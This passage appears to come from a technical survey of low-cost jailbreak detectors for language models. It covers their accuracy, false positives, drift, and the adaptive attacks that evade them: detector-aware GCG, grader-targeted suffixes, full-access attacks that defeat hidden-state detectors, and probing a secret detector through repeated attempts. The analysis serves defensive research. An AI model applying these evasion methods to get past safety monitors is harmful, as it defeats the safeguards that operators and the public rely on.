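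SelfGrader's lead over Llama Guard is large, and their false positive rates are similar. But the comparison used Llama Guard's printed label, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a lower threshold on Llama Guard's "unsafe" probability would have closed.

SelfGrader's settings also had a large effect. It let through 1.3% of the handwritten jailbreaks when it kept the 20 most likely grades, but 8.5% when it kept 10 and between 7.5% and 7.9% when it kept 40 or more. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the share let through from 1.3% to 36.9%. These experiments used prompts from the main test, so if the results guided the choice of 20 grades, the headline figures are somewhat optimistic. About 8% is a more cautious estimate for handwritten jailbreaks, and is still a good result.

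The number of grades matters less. On Llama 3, SelfGrader let through 11% of jailbreaks with two grades, 6% with ten, 2.5% with 101 and 2.2% with 1,000. Vicuna 13B has single tokens only for the digits 0 to 9, so SelfGrader used ten grades on that model. There, SelfGrader let through 18.5% of jailbreaks on average and 55% of the handwritten ones, about as many as Llama Guard did.

On two Qwen models, the paper reports no errors on roughly 2,200 jailbreaks and 2,100 benign prompts. These results need an independent check, because benchmarks of this size normally contain some debatable labels and OR-Bench consists of prompts chosen to be easy to misjudge. The paper also reports using 100 grades, but the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, one of the two models, splits numbers into single digits, so it is unclear how SelfGrader could read a two-digit grade from one token.

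### What the calibration theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem about the average grade from the maliciousness question. With enough anchors, and with high probability over how they are built, it bounds the distance between that average, s, and the correct grade under the operator's policy, s*:

|s − s*| ≤ a + b + (Q − 1)(ε + ε′)

The term a covers mistakes in the anchors' grades, and b covers any mismatch between the numerical scale and the policy. The term ε bounds any doubt the anchors leave about which policy they illustrate. The last term, ε′, bounds how far the model's digit probabilities are from those of an ideal learner that has seen the same anchors.

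The proof adds up these errors and assumes that each one has a limit, but the paper doesn't measure them. The limits would need to be small. With ten grades, perfect anchors and ε + ε′ = 0.2, the average could be off by up to 1.8, and the theorem would guarantee the right decision only for prompts whose correct grade is below 2.7 or above 6.3. If ε + ε′ reached 0.5, it wouldn't guarantee the right decision for any prompt.

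A bigger problem is that the assumption about the model has to hold for jailbreaks, which attackers write to make models behave in unintended ways. The theorem also leaves out the second question and the step that drops unlikely grades. It reasonably explains why good anchors should help, but it does not guarantee security. The experiments support the anchors better, because the share of jailbreaks let through varied by no more than half a percentage point when the group generated new sets of anchors five times.

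### Grading the prompt or reading the answer

Detectors that read the protected model's answer, such as MULI and Free Jailbreak Detection, add almost no computation, but what counts as suspicious varies from model to model. On a grading scale, the end that means "suspicious" is fixed, and the operator can set up the scale without collecting successful attacks. The grader also needs only the text of the prompt, whereas the main version of ProbGuard, by Huang and colleagues, needs the protected model's output probabilities.

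Grading the prompt requires extra inference. SelfGrader's two questions took 0.77 seconds, and Llama 3 took 0.86 seconds to answer a prompt without a detector, so grading first nearly doubles the wait. An operator could run both at once and hold back the answer until grading finishes, but this would generate some answers that no user will see. Memory use was only 640 megabytes because the protected model did its own grading. With a separate safety-trained model as the grader, it was 14 to 16 gigabytes, which is closer to what a developer using a closed API would need.

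A separate grader, even one trained for safety work, isn't necessarily more accurate than the model grading its own prompts. For the attacks on Llama 3, the group tried the models behind SelfDefend and GuardReasoner as graders, with ten grades. Both let through about 18% of jailbreaks, compared with 6% when Llama 3 graded the prompts itself. In the Vicuna tests, SelfDefend's model blocked 96% of the HumanEval programming tasks.

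The grader must also read text that the attacker wrote, which could include an instruction to give a low score. Meta warns that Llama Guard 3 may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks and prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues had limited success with adaptive attacks on SelfGrader, but attackers can test attacks on a downloaded copy of an open grader, as they can with GPT-2.

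## How the detectors do on unfamiliar attacks and ordinary traffic

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from tests in which the attacks and benign prompts resembled the detector's training data. A live service also receives attacks that nobody has collected yet, and its benign prompts are more numerous and varied than a benchmark's. Both differences make detectors less useful than their test scores suggest.

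### Attack types missing from the training data

Candogan and colleagues trained SPD, a classifier that uses the probabilities of the first five answer tokens, on one or two attack types at a time. The table shows the share of each attack type that SPD then caught on Vicuna 13B. "Simple adaptive attacks" also add an optimised suffix to the request. They adapt to the target model but were not designed to evade SPD.

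| Attack in the test | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | GCG and AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR | GCG and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 97.7% | 34% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Simple adaptive attacks | 70.9% | 0% | 63.3% | 46.2% | 92.4% |
| PAIR | 5.3% | 0% | 13.3% | 82.7% | 70.7% |
| PAP | 36% | 2.5% | 44% | 84% | 68% |

After training on GCG's gibberish suffixes, SPD caught 98% of GCG prompts and none of the AutoDAN prompts. After training on AutoDAN, it caught almost nothing else. (The 2.5% for PAP probably belongs one row higher, because the test had only 25 PAP prompts and 2.5% of 25 is less than one prompt.)

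Candogan's group concludes that the kind of attack used in training matters more than the specific attack. A classifier trained on PAIR caught 84% of prompts from PAP, which also uses a language model to write its prompts. One trained on GCG caught 71% of the simple adaptive attacks. Since retraining the classifier takes a couple of seconds, the group doesn't regard its dependence on training data as a major disadvantage. That is reasonable once someone has noticed a new kind of attack and collected successful examples, but until then the detector may offer no protection against it.

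Adding training examples of one attack can also worsen detection of another. When the group added GCG prompts to the PAIR training data, detection fell from 83% to 71% for PAIR and from 13% to 2% for AutoDAN.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in detectors that use a model's hidden states or gradients. Several of these detectors rely on a reference set of labelled benign and harmful prompts. Changing the harmful prompts in that set substantially changed which attacks the detectors caught, and better coverage of one type could mean worse coverage of others. Some detectors had a high AUC for an attack type but caught few attacks of that type at a low false positive rate. The paper therefore recommends reporting a separate true positive rate for each attack type.

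Test sets can also be less varied than they look. Tehabsim and colleagues found that every prompt in one published set of suffix attacks contained the same harmful request, and mainly the suffix differed. A detector could do well on that set by recognising the request. They built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

### Benign prompts outside the benchmarks

SPD's training data contained short factual questions and general instructions, but no set of programming tasks. When Candogan and colleagues tested SPD on 2,000 coding prompts, it wrongly flagged 67.6% of them on Vicuna. Adding 200 coding examples to the training data cut this to 8.6%. The first tokens of a reply to a coding prompt may be less predictable than those of an answer to a factual question, because the reply can open with code, a comment or an explanation.

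The problem depends heavily on the model. On Llama 2, without any extra training, SPD flagged only 0.2% of the same coding prompts. On Vicuna, it flagged only 1.4% of a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions.

Many detectors need only a new threshold for new traffic, not retraining. The usual procedure is to score a sample of benign prompts and set the threshold at the percentile that gives the allowed false positive rate, such as the 95th percentile for a rate of 5%. This works if the sample resembles the traffic.

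Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran the detectors on benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed. One of the detectors, MTK, tracks how a prompt's hidden states compare with 1,600 labelled examples from layer to layer. Its actual false positive rates were:

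| Model | Intended | Actual, on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 11.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 27.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5% | 25.2% |

A linear classifier on Llama 2's hidden states did little better, at 19.8%. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false positives closer to the target, but the detectors then missed many attacks of some types. The group did not test MULI or SPD, but detectors that use output probabilities also need a threshold, and SENTRY's threshold looked fragile in its own paper when tested on a second set of benign prompts.

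With 200 benign prompts, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the two highest scores, and the sample is too small to set a threshold for a 0.1% rate.

Hu and colleagues tested MULI, the classifier that uses the first answer token's probabilities, on a dataset OpenAI had published to evaluate its moderation tool. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, MULI caught about 25% of toxic prompts whether it was trained on ToxicChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 15% for both LlamaGuard and OpenAI's own classifier. These results show that MULI still ranks toxic prompts above benign ones on unfamiliar data. But they use the threshold that gives a 0.1% false positive rate on the test data itself, so an operator who kept a threshold set on earlier data might get a very different rate.

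### When attacks are rare

Even accurate error rates can mislead, because most prompts are benign. If a share r of all prompts is adversarial, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is:

precision = r · TPR / ( r · TPR + (1 − r) · FPR )

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose a service receives a million prompts and one in a thousand is adversarial, which makes 1,000 adversarial prompts and 999,000 benign ones:

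| Detector | TPR | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD on Vicuna 13B | 93.7% | 11.8% | 937 | 117,882 | 0.8% |
| SPD on Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 1 in 2,400 | 998 | 416 | 71% |
| MULI on Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 0.1% | 425 | 999 | 30% |

On Vicuna, SPD finds nearly all the attacks but also raises about 118,000 false alarms. MULI misses more than half of its targets, but its flags are almost 40 times as likely to be correct as SPD's.

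The rows come from different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. SPD's rates are for successful jailbreaks and fairly tidy benign prompts, while MULI's are for toxic prompts from ToxicChat, only a quarter of which were jailbreaks. SPD might well do worse on ToxicChat.

The false positive rate has to be below 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct at this rate of attack, and confirming such a low rate takes a lot of benign prompts. SPD flagged none of 2,000 factual questions on Llama 2. If its true false positive rate on such questions were 0.15%, it would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them (0.9985²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That rate would mean about 1,500 false flags in the example. Factual questions are also among the easiest prompts to recognise as benign.

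The rate of one in a thousand is only an illustration. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) searched about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a publicly available chatbot, and found 54 jailbreaks, or one in 365. The true share may be higher, because they examined only prompts for which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the model Mistral's answer. At one in 365, MULI's precision would rise to 54%, but SPD's on Vicuna would still be only 2%.

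False alarms also accumulate over long sessions. If a detector checks an AI agent's work 500 times and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Checks within a session are not independent, so the actual figure could be lower. This problem arises in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which tests a hidden-state classifier on benign sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens.

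These numbers matter less if a flag has mild consequences. A service could send 118,000 prompts to a second, slower detector, but it could not refuse them all or have people read them.

### Jailbreaks that change over time

To measure how quickly a detector goes out of date, Piet and colleagues built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to classify the text of prompts, so their detector doesn't use token probabilities. After training on the first month of data, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

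The group then retrained the detector every week, using its own predictions as the labels for new prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the version without retraining. Retraining on human labels did no better. The self-trained detector could not reach that false positive rate when it started with only one week of labelled data.

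The slow decline is partly due to how the group built the dataset. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from just 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the prompts that worked. The group sampled templates according to their votes and filled each one with a different harmful request, so the same templates recur often. The dataset had no GCG or AutoDAN prompts. When the group tested the detector on these, it caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that had led to harmful answers.

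In another experiment, closer to the design of MULI and SPD, the group left a Llama model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 96.4% of jailbreaks without retraining, 95.6% when retrained on its own labels and 99.9% when retrained on human labels. The 0.8-point drop comes from a single run and could be chance, but there is no sign that a small classifier can stay up to date by retraining on its own labels.

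Piet and colleagues propose detecting new kinds of attack by what the prompts do. When a moderation tool flags an answer as harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak template from the request inside it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the template and gives the resulting prompts to a model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the template as a general-purpose jailbreak. This method caught 79% of the harmful GCG prompts and 51% of the harmful AutoDAN prompts. It is too slow to run on every prompt and starts only after an attack has produced a harmful answer, but it can supply the examples that a faster detector needs.

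A different approach is to watch for a change in the attacks as a group. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measure how far each prompt's hidden state lies from those of each known attack method. They convert the distance into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of known examples at least as far away) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of held-out examples of that method. With 99 examples, a typical prompt has about 49 that are at least as far away, so p = 0.5 and −ln p = 0.7. A prompt farther away than all of them has p = 0.01 and −ln p = 4.6. The detector averages −ln p over the last ten prompts for each known method and takes the smallest average. If that stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, no known method explains the recent attacks well, and it raises an alarm.

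The group tested this on eleven attack methods and four open models, treating one method at a time as unknown. The detector detected 46% of the switches to an unknown method, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. Most of the missed switches were to methods that resembled a known one, and detection had a correlation of 0.98 with distance from the nearest known method. Some of these misses may be harmless, because an existing detector has a better chance against attacks similar to ones it was trained on, as SPD did against PAP after training on PAIR.

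When the group replayed attacks on Llama 2 7B, MTK alone blocked 39.7% of those that had originally succeeded, and adding the two alarm systems raised this to 47.1% and 49.7%. The calculation assumes that closer review stops every attack after an alarm. A larger limitation is that the streams contained only attack prompts. If only one prompt in a thousand were an attack, an operator would first need a way to pick out the attacks, including unknown kinds.

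### Hidden states compared with output probabilities

A provider can use the model's hidden states as well as its output probabilities to detect attacks, because some of the evidence may disappear by the time the model computes its output.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* tests this with entropy. It uses the logit lens to compute token probabilities at eight layers for every position in the prompt. It then uses Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of positions, to measure whether entropy tends to rise or fall from the start of the prompt to the end. The table gives AUCs, and its middle layer is about 69% of the way through the network.

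| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, middle layer, one pair of datasets | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Trend, middle layer, same pair | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Trend, middle layer, average of six pairs | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Trend, final layer, average of six pairs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Trend, middle layer, harder benign prompts | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

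The entropy trend performed more consistently across models than average entropy, though average entropy did better on Qwen3. The middle layer did much better than the final one on Gemma, moderately better on Llama and negligibly better on Qwen3. Harmful prompts had falling entropy on Llama and Qwen3 but rising entropy on Gemma.

The last row uses benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. The AUC falls below 0.5, so the benign prompts generally scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The paper concludes that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together more than whether it is harmful. The harmful prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, so the results provide little evidence about detecting jailbreaks. They also don't show that a detector using the answer's first tokens would improve by moving to a middle layer, because the experiment measured entropy across the prompt.

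Candogan and colleagues compared probabilities and hidden states more directly by replacing the probabilities in SPD with hidden states. On Vicuna, the hidden-state version gave far fewer false positives but caught fewer PAP prompts. On Llama 2, the two versions did about equally well. Every attack type in the test was also in the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which version is better at detecting new types of attack.

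Other work suggests that detectors based on hidden states have much the same weakness. The classifiers in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of misuse detectors that need little compute, classifiers trained on short inputs fail to generalise to long ones.

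One likely reason is that a hidden state also carries a lot of information about where a prompt came from. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a classifier on a middle layer separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.93, but it also separated two collections of harmless text with an AUC of 0.79. A classifier on an earlier layer was better at telling the harmless collections apart (0.87) than at recognising harm (0.64). If the harmful and benign training prompts come from different collections, a classifier can score well by learning the difference in style.

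Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, report that jailbreak and benign prompts form separate clusters, and that the pattern is similar across the models they examined, including GPT-J. GPT-J has no safety training and so no refusal to suppress, which means the clusters could reflect the wording of jailbreaks. Similarly, MULI's partial success with GPT-2 probably reflects the subject of the prompt.

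Hidden states can still be useful with suitable training data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a hidden-state classifier reduced the share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged from 8.3% to 0.6%, at a threshold set for 5% false positives. The attacks were recordings, so they could not adapt to the classifier. Language models used as classifiers did better on isolated requests at low false positive rates.

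### Older models and reasoning models

The evidence on token-probability detectors comes mostly from small or old models. The open models used to test MULI, SPD and Free Jailbreak Detection have at most 13 billion parameters, and most date from 2023. Candogan and colleagues also tested SPD on Llama 3, and it caught 49 of 50 GCG prompts and 17 of 20 PAIR prompts and flagged about 2% of benign prompts. They used the reduced version of SPD in their tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

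Candogan's group expects detection to get easier as safety training improves. MULI did work better with models that were more resistant to jailbreaks, but it caught fewer toxic prompts with the newer Llama 3 8B than with Llama 2 7B.

The lack of tests on reasoning models is a bigger gap. The tests of MULI and SPD used models that start their answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model's first tokens are part of its thinking. Many services hide the thinking, so the first token a user sees may be the thousandth that the model generated.

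A detector could use the token probabilities at the start of the thinking or at the start of the visible answer. If the thinking opens with a stock phrase, the probabilities for its first token will reveal little, except perhaps those of the very unlikely tokens that help MULI. By the start of the visible answer, the thinking may have pushed the probability of a refusal so close to 0 or 1 that it shows little doubt, much as happened when Chegini's group had models reason before classifying text.

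Ri and colleagues studied the hidden states of reasoning models but not their output probabilities. *What Intermediate Layers Know* lists thinking models among those that still need study, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls safeguards designed for such models "early efforts". The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could train one version of MULI on an open reasoning model's first thinking token and another on its first answer token, then measure how many jailbreaks each catches at a false positive rate of 0.1% on real users' prompts.

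## How the detectors do against attackers who know them

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from attacks designed to defeat the model, not the detector. An adaptive attack must get a harmful answer from the model and also look benign to the detector, so a good test reports how often the attack escaped detection and how often it still worked. Some of the tests below report only one of these rates.

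The results also depend on what the attacker knows. Someone with a model's weights can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the output. Someone who also has the detector can score every attempt with it without sending anything to the provider. A customer of a closed service may learn only that the service blocked a prompt. The table lists the knowledge each attack used.

| Test | Model's weights | Detector | Threshold |
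|---|---|---|---|
| Free Jailbreak Detection, direct attack | Yes | Yes | Irrelevant, since AUC covers all thresholds |
| Free Jailbreak Detection, transferred attack | Another model's | Yes | Irrelevant, for the same reason |
| SPD | Yes | Its general idea, but not the trained classifier | No |
| SelfGrader, attacks guided by responses | No | No | No |
| SelfGrader, suffix search | Not needed | Which answer means "allow" | No |
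| Four detectors based on hidden states or gradients, and MTK | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Opposite results for two similar detectors

Free Jailbreak Detection flags a prompt when the model is unsure of its first answer token. Chen and colleagues attacked it on Vicuna 7B with a version of GCG that took the detector into account. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model and the detector, the detector's AUC fell to 0.476, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On Vicuna, the AUC was 0.902 against attacks prepared on Llama 2 and 0.889 against attacks prepared on Guanaco.

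The transferred attacks were easier to detect than ordinary GCG prompts, which were made with Vicuna's weights but without regard to the detector and had given an AUC of 0.73. A suffix tuned to one model may leave another model's probabilities spread over many possible openings to its answer. Many of the transferred prompts may also have failed as jailbreaks. Chen's group gives no success rates for the adaptive attacks. This also weakens the direct result, since a prompt that passes the detector but is then refused does no harm.

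Candogan and colleagues got the opposite result with SPD, the classifier that uses the 50 largest probabilities at each of the first five answer tokens. They attacked Llama 2 7B with GCG and added a penalty for output probabilities that differed from the average for benign prompts. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions p and q are:

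D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Without the penalty, the attack usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps. With the penalty, the group found no successful attack in 500 steps, although they tried every harmful request in their dataset with two random seeds. In the one example they show in detail, the ordinary attack worked at step 25. The penalised attack made progress on both goals at first, but after step 200 both measures only fluctuated. The group suggests that getting a harmful answer with natural-looking probabilities may be impossible.

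The evidence for that is weak, mainly because the attack never used SPD's trained classifier. A real attacker would only need to get a prompt onto the benign side of the classifier's boundary, not match an average. In the group's own figures, individual benign prompts diverged from the average by 0.03 to 0.62, and ordinary GCG attacks diverged by 0.2 to 0.5, well inside the benign range. Yet SPD caught nearly all GCG prompts on Llama 2, so it must rely on something that this divergence doesn't capture. The attack's failure to reduce the divergence is therefore weak evidence that SPD is hard to fool.

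An average can also be unlike any of the prompts that went into it. Suppose half of all benign answers almost certainly begin with "The" and the other half with "Here". The average gives each word a probability of about 50%, which is an uncertain opening of the kind that SPD associates with attacks. (This may matter less on Llama 2, where the average benign prompt had a divergence of only 0.21.)

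The search was also narrow. It used one optimiser and only 500 steps to meet two goals, when the ordinary attack can take 300 steps to meet one. The group did not try the same penalty with AutoDAN or PAIR, which produce readable prompts. A failed attack by a defence's own designers has often been weak evidence that the defence is robust. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

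The choice of model may explain part of the conflict. Llama 2, a 2023 model, resists jailbreaks so well that Candogan's group didn't test PAIR on it. The group reports no adaptive attack on Vicuna, where SPD was much less accurate. Chen's group ran its adaptive test only on Vicuna. Nobody has run the same adaptive attack against both detectors on the same model, so the two results can't show which detector is harder to evade.

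The detectors also differ in how much evading them conflicts with the attacker's main goal. GCG is designed to make the model confident of an agreeable opening, and Free Jailbreak Detection treats a confident opening as a sign of a benign prompt, so jailbreaking the model and evading the detector are largely the same goal. SPD uses more of the distribution, which should make it harder to evade. But it still uses only the first five tokens of an answer, and harmful and harmless answers often open in the same way. If a harmful answer is unnatural in some way, that may not show so early.

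There is even less evidence about how MULI and ProbGuard, which also use token probabilities, do against attackers who know them, because their papers report no attack aimed at the detector itself.

### Attackers who learn from the responses

An attacker without the model's weights can still try a prompt, read the response and revise the prompt. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested SelfGrader against three programs that automate this process. SelfGrader averages a model's grades for how dangerous a prompt is. Llama 3 8B was both the protected model and the grader, and each program worked on 100 harmful requests.

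| Attack program | Harmful answers, no detector | Prompts that passed SelfGrader | Harmful answers with SelfGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 14% | 20% | 6% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49% | 5% | 2% |
| X-Teaming | 91% | 0% | 0% |

SelfGrader let through 8.3% of prompts on average, compared with 2.5% in the main test, where most of the attacks were fixed in advance. It did much better than Llama Guard, which let through 61%, although the comparison again used Llama Guard's printed label. Against TAP, however, SelfGrader let through more prompts than GuardReasoner (7%), WildGuard (8%) or the intent version of SelfDefend (12%).

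These attackers were not very strong. TAP used Vicuna 13B to write its prompts, and LLM-Fuzzer could make at most 200 queries per request. It is also unclear how much the programs learned from being blocked. The paper says in one place that they used the detector's feedback, but elsewhere mentions only feedback from the protected model.

The group also tried an attack that takes the detector into account. It searches for a suffix that makes the grader more likely to give an "allow" answer, which is "safe" for Llama Guard and a grade of 0 for SelfGrader. The group added the resulting suffixes to 1,000 handwritten jailbreaks:

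| Detector | Let through, no suffix | Let through, with suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| SelfDefend (direct version) | 26.0% | 29.2% |
| SelfGrader | 1.3% | 0% |

SelfGrader's perfect score means little here, because the suffixes made the jailbreaks easier to detect for two of the three detectors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack gained little. They suggest that the long grading prompt around the request dilutes the suffix's effect, and that SelfGrader is harder to manipulate because it combines average grades from two questions. But combining the grades also means that the search did not target the score SelfGrader uses, which was also a gap in the SPD experiment.

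Another test used the Emoji Attack, which disrupts how judge models split a request into tokens. The average share of attacks that SelfGrader let through hardly changed, going from 2.5% to 2.2%, but its share for handwritten jailbreaks rose from 1.3% to 9.1%. The group warns that future attacks may try to manipulate the grading prompt or the probabilities of the digits, and recommends continuous monitoring.

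### Full access to the model and the detector

In the harshest of these tests, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker full access. Their paper, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced MTK, a detector that tracks a prompt's hidden states from layer to layer, and they attacked four existing detectors to show why a new one was needed. HiddenDetect, HSF and SaP use hidden states, and GradSafe uses gradients. None of the four uses output token probabilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors such as MULI and SPD, which do.

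The group set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 benign prompts, then adapted GCG to each detector. The last two columns show the estimated share of attacks that both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection.

| Detector | Caught, ordinary GCG | Caught, adaptive, Llama 2 7B | Caught, adaptive, Vicuna 7B | Harmful and undetected, Llama 2 7B | Harmful and undetected, Vicuna 7B |
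|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

On Vicuna, the four older detectors caught none of the adaptive attacks, and most of the attacks still worked. Hidden states hold more information than output probabilities, but that did not protect these detectors from an attacker who could see everything. Using hidden states instead of output probabilities may make a detector more accurate on ordinary attacks, as it did for SPD on Vicuna, without making it harder to evade.

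MTK did far better, but its designers also designed the attacks on it. MTK scores a prompt by ranking its neighbours among the labelled examples. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't use gradients on them directly, and the designers used three substitute objectives. Across 27 combinations of objective and setting, the estimated share of harmful, undetected attacks never exceeded 19%. A better substitute, or a search that needs no gradients, might succeed more often.

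The estimates for MTK are also less certain than they look. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues multiply the attack's success rate by the share of attacks that MTK missed, which is correct only if success and detection are independent. On Llama 2, 72% of attacks worked and MTK missed 24%, so they estimate that 17% both worked and escaped detection. The true figure could be anywhere from close to zero, if the missed attacks were mostly failures, to 24%, if they all worked.

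Even 17% is not reassuring if the attacker has full access, because they can test prompts privately on the model and the detector, then use only the ones that work. The average over all attempts matters much more when each attempt has to go through the provider.

### Keeping the detector secret

Given their result, Chen and colleagues suggest that operators hide the detection method from attackers. They add that transferred attacks, which their detector resisted, are more common in practice.

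Their transfer experiment doesn't test the first suggestion, because the attacks still took the detector into account. The attacker just didn't have the weights of the model under attack. The closest thing to a test of secrecy is the comparison on Vicuna, where the detector's AUC was 0.73 against ordinary GCG and 0.476 against the adaptive version. Hiding the detector helped, but an AUC of 0.73 is still poor. Keeping the weights private seems to have helped more, with AUCs of about 0.9, but it is hard to be sure without success rates for the transferred attacks.

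A company can most plausibly keep its detector secret if it runs its own closed model with its own detector. An outsider then has neither the weights nor the detector's score, and every experiment is recorded on an account that the company can suspend. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the detector. Many developers use detectors that anyone can study. For example, NVIDIA publishes the default thresholds for its perplexity rules, and Candogan's group released its code and data. A developer can keep its choice of detector private, but an attacker can guess it from a short list.

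Attackers can also learn about a secret detector from its decisions, because each blocked prompt tells them something about where the boundary lies. If a detector caught 90% of attempts and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 52% chance of getting at least one past it in seven tries (1 − 0.9⁷). Real attempts are not independent, since variations on one prompt tend to get similar scores, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. The provider's best defence is to notice the repeated flags, which works only if the attacker can't easily open new accounts. A provider could instead record the flag and answer anyway, so the attacker learns nothing from the detector, but then the harmful answer goes out.

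Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works and keep only a key secret, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. The owner can replace a stolen key, but a detector has no real equivalent. Although retraining a small classifier like SPD's is quick, a new one trained on similar data will probably have a similar decision boundary, so a prompt that evaded the old classifier may well evade the new one. Training on examples of the new attack is a better remedy, but the operator has to notice the attack first.

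Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to find weaknesses before attackers do. But Candogan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a detector can help attackers find ways around it. A reasonable compromise for a provider is to keep the trained classifier and the threshold private, but test the detector as though the attacker had both. That way the provider doesn't rely on secrecy and knows how much protection would remain if the details leaked.

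### Stopping only unsophisticated attackers

A more modest defence of these detectors is that they don't have to stop everyone. Most people who try to jailbreak a model copy a prompt from a website or use a published tool, rather than running an optimiser against the model's detector. Those prompts and tools leave patterns that a detector can learn. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes the outputs of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as statistically unusual and easily broken by small edits, with the adversarial content in a compact region. This fits GCG much better than PAIR's fluent prose, but it explains why detectors that need little compute can catch so many automated attacks.

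This argument holds when the harm grows with the number of successful attacks. If a thousand people are trying to get abusive messages out of a chatbot, stopping 900 prevents most of the harm. A detector that adds almost nothing to running costs is worth having in that case, even if a skilled attacker can defeat it. It can also reduce the number of prompts a slower, more accurate detector has to check, as long as prompts that pass the first check don't automatically skip the second.

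The argument fails when one successful attack is enough to cause the harm, as when someone steals private data or gets instructions for a weapon. The people most likely to cause that kind of harm may also be the most willing to spend time evading a detector. The share of all attacks that a detector stops is then the wrong measure, because it mostly reflects attackers who are not the main concern.

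One skilled person can find a prompt that evades a detector and post it for others to copy. A successful prompt often works for more than one request, as Candogan's group found when it reused GCG suffixes. Software can also give anyone who can run it some of the abilities of a sophisticated attacker. X-Teaming used an open model, Qwen2.5 32B, to plan and refine its conversations, and it got harmful answers from an unprotected Llama 3 8B for 91 of 100 requests.

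How long a detector stays useful against unskilled attackers therefore depends on how quickly its operator notices a new evasion and retrains the detector. Piet and colleagues proposed a method that could help. It looks for prompt templates that produce several kinds of harmful answer, so it depends on what a prompt does and not on the detector that the prompt evaded.

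## What exposed probabilities reveal about a model, its prompts and its training data

Besides helping attackers get past a detector, token probabilities can give automated jailbreak searches finer feedback than text does. They can also help outsiders work out a model's size, some of its weights, the hidden instructions in its prompt, and text from its training data. Competitors can train their own models on the probabilities. Some of these leaks require nearly the whole probability distribution, while others work almost as well from text alone.

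### Why logits reveal a model's width

The matrix W that turns a hidden state into logits is fixed, and the hidden state is much shorter than the list of logits, so a given model can produce only a small part of all conceivable lists. The number of entries in the hidden state is the model's width. Here is an invented model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five words:

| Word | Row of W | Logits for prompt A, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt B, (1, 2) | Prompt C, (5, 5) |
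|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
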